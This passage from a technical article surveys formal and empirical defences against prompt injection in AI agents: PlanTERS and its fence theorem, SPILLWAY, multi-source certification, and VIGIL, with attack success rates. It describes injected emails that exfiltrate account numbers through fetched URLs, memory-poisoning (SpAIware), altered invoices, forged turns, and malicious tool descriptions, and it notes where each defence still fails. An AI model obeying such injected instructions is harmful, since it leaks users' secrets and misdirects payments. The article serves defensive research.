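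- the attacker observes something different.

Relative security requires that whenever two runs of the real agent leak a pair, two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The reference runs may use different text from the attacker. If an email without a meeting request tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, the leak is allowed because a genuine request would have revealed the same calendar. If the email also extracts a password reset code, the agent violates the definition because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

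The comparison can pass an agent that leaks more than the plan allows. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a PIN and learn whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart, so the agent counts as relatively secure even though the attacker learned far more than one guess would reveal. The agent fails a stricter version that Dongol defines, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets.

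### Two summarisers

Two of Dongol's examples differ only in the monitor. In both, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the plan has three steps. The agent also has a tool called Fetch, which opens web pages. The attacker's email tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's site, with Alice's account number in the address.

| Step of the plan | Reference agent | Leaky Summariser | Fenced Summariser |
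|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account number | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Read the email | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it, and the monitor revokes Fetch |
| Write the summary | Writes it | First fetches the attacker's page, then writes it | First tries to fetch the page and is refused, then writes it |

Two runs with the same email and different account numbers show that the Leaky Summariser is insecure. The attacker's server receives a different address in each run, so the runs leak that pair of numbers. The reference agent never fetches anything, so no email makes it leak the pair. In the Fenced Summariser, the model follows the same instruction, but the attacker observes nothing in either run.

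### The fence theorem

The fence theorem extends the second result to every plan. A fence is a monitor that revokes a fixed set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. An agent with a fence is relatively secure if

1. the fence covers every tool that an injection can call,
2. nothing restores those tools afterwards,
3. each injection produces a single call, and
4. the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so that when it obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.

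The contents of an injected call may still depend on anything in the agent's memory, including the secrets. The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls the monitor allows, but not their timing or any refusals. The theorem applies to runs that end. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, it also requires that the model cannot keep obeying forever.

The proof compares the real agent and the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has seen no injected instructions, so both agents take the same steps. After it, the real agent may request an injected call. The monitor denies the call without any visible effect while the reference agent waits, and then both take the next step of the plan. The attacker therefore observes the same thing from both agents. This also satisfies the uniform version of the definition.

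Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole theory of about 31,600 lines. An AI coding assistant helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle checked each one, so the assistant's involvement doesn't cast doubt on their validity. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions describe a real agent.

Dongol's other examples show why the conditions matter. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and then revokes its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is revoked. If the agent revokes the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, anything already in memory is still exposed. In an agent that processes one report after another, restoring the tool for the second report lets the model act on instructions in the first email, which is still in its context. The tool is safe to restore only in a fresh session,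 after everything the model retained has been cleared.

Long-term memory can carry an injected instruction into a fresh session. In SpAIware, a reported attack, ChatGPT saved a malicious instruction from a document to its memory, which then loaded into every later conversation. The fence works in Dongol's model of this attack if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted text.

The single-call condition excludes a subtler attack. Suppose the plan sends an email back to its author, and an injected program overwrites the stored email with a secret. The plan then sends the secret, although the program made no call itself. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents this, if the fence also covers anything the programs can read.

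A fence would make the invoice assistant useless. Because an email can ask for a payment, the fence would have to revoke the payment tool before the assistant read any invoices. The employee could instead approve payments. If they approve the next payment without specifying it, an injected payment can use up the approval first. If the approval has to specify the exact account and amount, the monitor refuses any other payment. Dongol proves that approving exact calls is secure in a similar example, but only if the attacker can't see when messages arrive.

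### What the proofs assume about a sanitiser

A sanitiser is an optional part of PlanTERS, and a trusted one. Let σ(v) be the rewritten form of an untrusted text v, and let parse(t) be the call that the model would make if it treated the text t as an instruction, or ⊥ if it finds no instruction there. The proof with a sanitiser assumes that

parse(σ(v)) = ⊥ for every v.

Under this assumption, the model never has an instruction to obey, so the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent. The agent is therefore relatively secure with any plan and any monitor, even if the attacker can see timing.

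All the difficulty is in establishing the assumption. It concerns the sanitiser and the model together, because no sanitiser can work with a model that treats every text as an instruction. Dongol suggests establishing it with an interface that passes only values in a fixed format. Training the model to ignore instructions in data may also help, but it does not prove that the assumption holds.

None of the rewriters for ordinary prose in the earlier sections comes with a proof of this condition. A re-check can't supply one because it tests one rewritten text at a time, while the condition covers every text an attacker could write. An agent that relies on Soft Instruction Control or CommandSans so gets no guarantee from this result. It could get one from a fence, which allows for hostile text. If a sanitiser behind the fence fails, the fence theorem still covers the text the model receives,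 provided the sanitiser has no tools and no access to secrets.

Dongol applies the same reasoning to the marks that Spotlighting puts on untrusted text. For any marking that keeps different texts distinct, some possible model can recover the original text and follow the instructions in it. Spotlighting is secure in PlanTERS only if one assumes that the model doesn't follow instructions in marked text.

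### Harm that leaks nothing

Relative security concerns what the attacker learns. An agent that makes an injected payment of a fixed amount to account B can still be relatively secure, because the attacker observes the same payment whatever the firm's private data are and so learns no secret. Dongol explicitly leaves such hijacking out of scope. A fence on the payment tool would block the payment, but the proof does not cover payments.

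An altered invoice is even harder for these guarantees to cover. If the plan is to pay whatever account the email names, the reference agent also pays the attacker, without following any instruction in the email.

PlanTERS also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow. It also doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

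A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so a separate test is needed to check whether the agent still completes its tasks. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent with CaMeL-style tags drafts a reply from private notes and an email, and the monitor refuses to send anything derived from the notes. The agent is secure however the model that reads the email behaves, but it can never send an honest reply. In another example, the plan sends one of two harmless constants depending on the model's answer, and the choice between them leaks one bit of the notes past the tags. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol does not model it.

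Removing tools can make an agent fail the test. Suppose the plan sends a report to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same report through another tool. The agent is still relatively secure because the reference agent leaks the report too. If the monitor revokes the tool the plan uses, the reference agent no longer leaks the report, and the same injection counts as a violation.

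### SPILLWAY's check on destinations

*SPILLWAY* covers some of the actions that PlanTERS leaves out. It needs no fixed plan and checks an action's destination, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment.

The check relies on the structure of tool results. When a mail tool returns an email, the sender's address is in a field of its own, while the attacker's instructions are in the body. SPILLWAY collects identities from such fields into an index and ignores any that appear only in free text. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

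1. If the user named the destination, or the index contains it and no free text repeats it, the check allows the action.
2. Otherwise, fixed rules may allow it, for example when the destination is a stored contact detail of someone the user mentioned.
3. If the rules don't apply, a local language model acts as a judge. It answers two questions: whether the user's task implies this destination, and whether the user requested this action and content. Both answers must be yes.
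4. The judge never gets to consider a destination that appears in text the sanitiser removed.

The sanitiser is a separate set of rules that needs no language model. It removes text that addresses the agent, claims that an account has changed, and forged conversation turns. It records most of what it removes, and step 4 uses that record.

The paper proves that if attackers can write only in free-text fields, the lookup in step 1 refuses every destination that comes from their text and not from the user's task. Their wording makes no difference, because the lookup doesn't interpret it. The proof also identifies the remaining routes for such a destination, which are the rules and the judge, but it doesn't bound how often attacks succeed through them.

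### Why SPILLWAY still cleans the text

With SPILLWAY, the standard AgentDojo attack did not redirect any actions in 2,847 trials across three models and four environments. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 30.5%. Agents with SPILLWAY also completed more tasks under attack than undefended agents (47.4%, compared with 41.7%), and nearly as many when there was no attack (52.2%, compared with 54%).

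In the component tests, which used Qwen3 8B, the destination check's fixed rules stopped every attack on their own. But a model that has read an injection tends to keep attempting the attacker's task and neglect the user's, even if the check refuses each harmful call. Adding the sanitiser, which cleans the text, increased the share of tasks completed under attack from about 18% to 29% in the Slack environment and from 24% to 34% in the travel environment.

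The sanitiser matters for security once the judge is added. Adding the judge to the destination check recovered some legitimate banking tasks, but when the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account. With the sanitiser on, the text containing that account was removed, so the account never reached the judge. The component tests do not include the sanitiser alone, but such a test would reveal little with this attack, because one of the sanitiser's rules matches the tags that the benchmark places around its injections.

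Harder attacks rarely succeeded against SPILLWAY. In 665 trials with forged conversation turns, none succeeded, and the share of tasks completed in the workplace environment rose from 5% to 42%. The trained attacker PISmith succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, compared with 56.8% with no defence. Another 389 optimised injections all failed, but the designers had used four of them as examples when writing the rules. Of 144 that the designers had not used, 1.4% succeeded. None of these attackers received feedback from SPILLWAY, so the results don't show how well the rules and the judge would withstand a search for attacks that get past them.

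The proof also does not apply if the attacker can write in an identity field, as anyone who sends an email does. SPILLWAY still blocked the one such attack that had worked on the undefended agent, in part because the email repeated the attacker's address in its body. An attacker who asked for a reply would not need to include the address there.

The outcome for the altered invoice would probably depend on the judge. The lookup refuses the invoice's account number because it is in free text, but it would refuse account A on a genuine invoice for the same reason. The email contains no announcement for the sanitiser to remove, and the user did ask for a payment, so the judge has little basis for treating the two invoices differently.

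### Certifying the values in an action

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, certify the values in a structured action, such as the payee, amount and account in a payment. Their certificate assumes that an attacker controls at most k independent sources. A program compares what the sources report, and the agent acts only if the evidence leaves one possible action.

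Suppose at most one source can be corrupt (k = 1), and three independent sources give the supplier's account as A, A and B. If B were right, two sources would be corrupt, which exceeds the limit, so the program can pay A. With only two sources, one for A and one for B, either could be the corrupt one, so the program has to refer the payment to a person.

Pandey and colleagues prove that this rule is the best possible. As in the proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the same documents could come from two different situations. If two actions are both consistent with the limit, any program that never makes a wrong payment must therefore refuse. When N sources all agree before the attack, the right value survives k corruptions only if N > 2k.

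The sources have to be independent, so copies don't count. In a study of 450 software packages, 16% appeared to have three separate records of where their code came from. But two of those records depended on GitHub, so an attacker who compromised one repository could forge both. No package had three independent sources. Among 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about 15% had three or more issuing authorities, and three-quarters had only one. These figures are upper bounds, and neither dataset contains payments.

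Comparison can't certify a value that has only one source. For a supplier's account, Pandey and colleagues require that the account match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a trusted list. Protection against the altered invoice then comes from a trusted record rather than the vote, as it does with checking the account number on file.

In this defence, a model reads each document separately, without any cleaning, so an injection can change only that document's vote. In a test with five documents per payment, one of them hostile, four of five models followed every injection. When those four read all the documents together, they made a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. The certificate allowed no wrong payments in 54 attacks per model, although a true rate of about 5% for any one model would still be consistent with this. The test also supplied much more corroboration than a firm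 usually has for an invoice. The same model reads every document, so a consistent reading error would corrupt all the votes at once. The proof assumes that this does not happen.

### VIGIL's check before committing

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's proposed actions without needing a fixed plan or several sources. A language model derives constraints from the user's request, such as allowing payments only to merchants. Another step rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency. The agent then proposes several courses of action, and a verifier, also a language model, checks whether each one meets the constraints and serves the request. If a proposal fails, the agent tries another. CausalArmor, by contrast, executes the agent's second choice without checking it.

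The tests include attackers who provide tools, and can therefore put instructions in a tool's description or its error messages. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks through tools succeed | Attacks through data succeed | Tasks completed under attacks through tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| CaMeL | 25.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| VIGIL | 8.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
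| VIGIL without rewriting | 24.2% | 12.3% | 18.6% |
| VIGIL without the verifier | 45.1% | 7.0% | 13.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack through data, as it was designed to. It did worse against attacks through tools because its planner, which is kept from seeing emails, still has to read the tool descriptions, and the attacker had written some of them.

In VIGIL, verification mattered more against attacks through tools, and rewriting mattered more against attacks through data. Removing either one let through many attacks that the other didn't stop, so they evidently fail on different texts at least sometimes.

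Lin and colleagues report measurements but no proof, and they did not adapt the attacks to VIGIL. VIGIL did worst against malicious tools described as improved versions of ordinary ones, such as a file reader that also writes summaries. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a description may contain no command to remove, and using the tool fits the user's request, so the rewriter and the verifier can both work as designed and still let the attack through.
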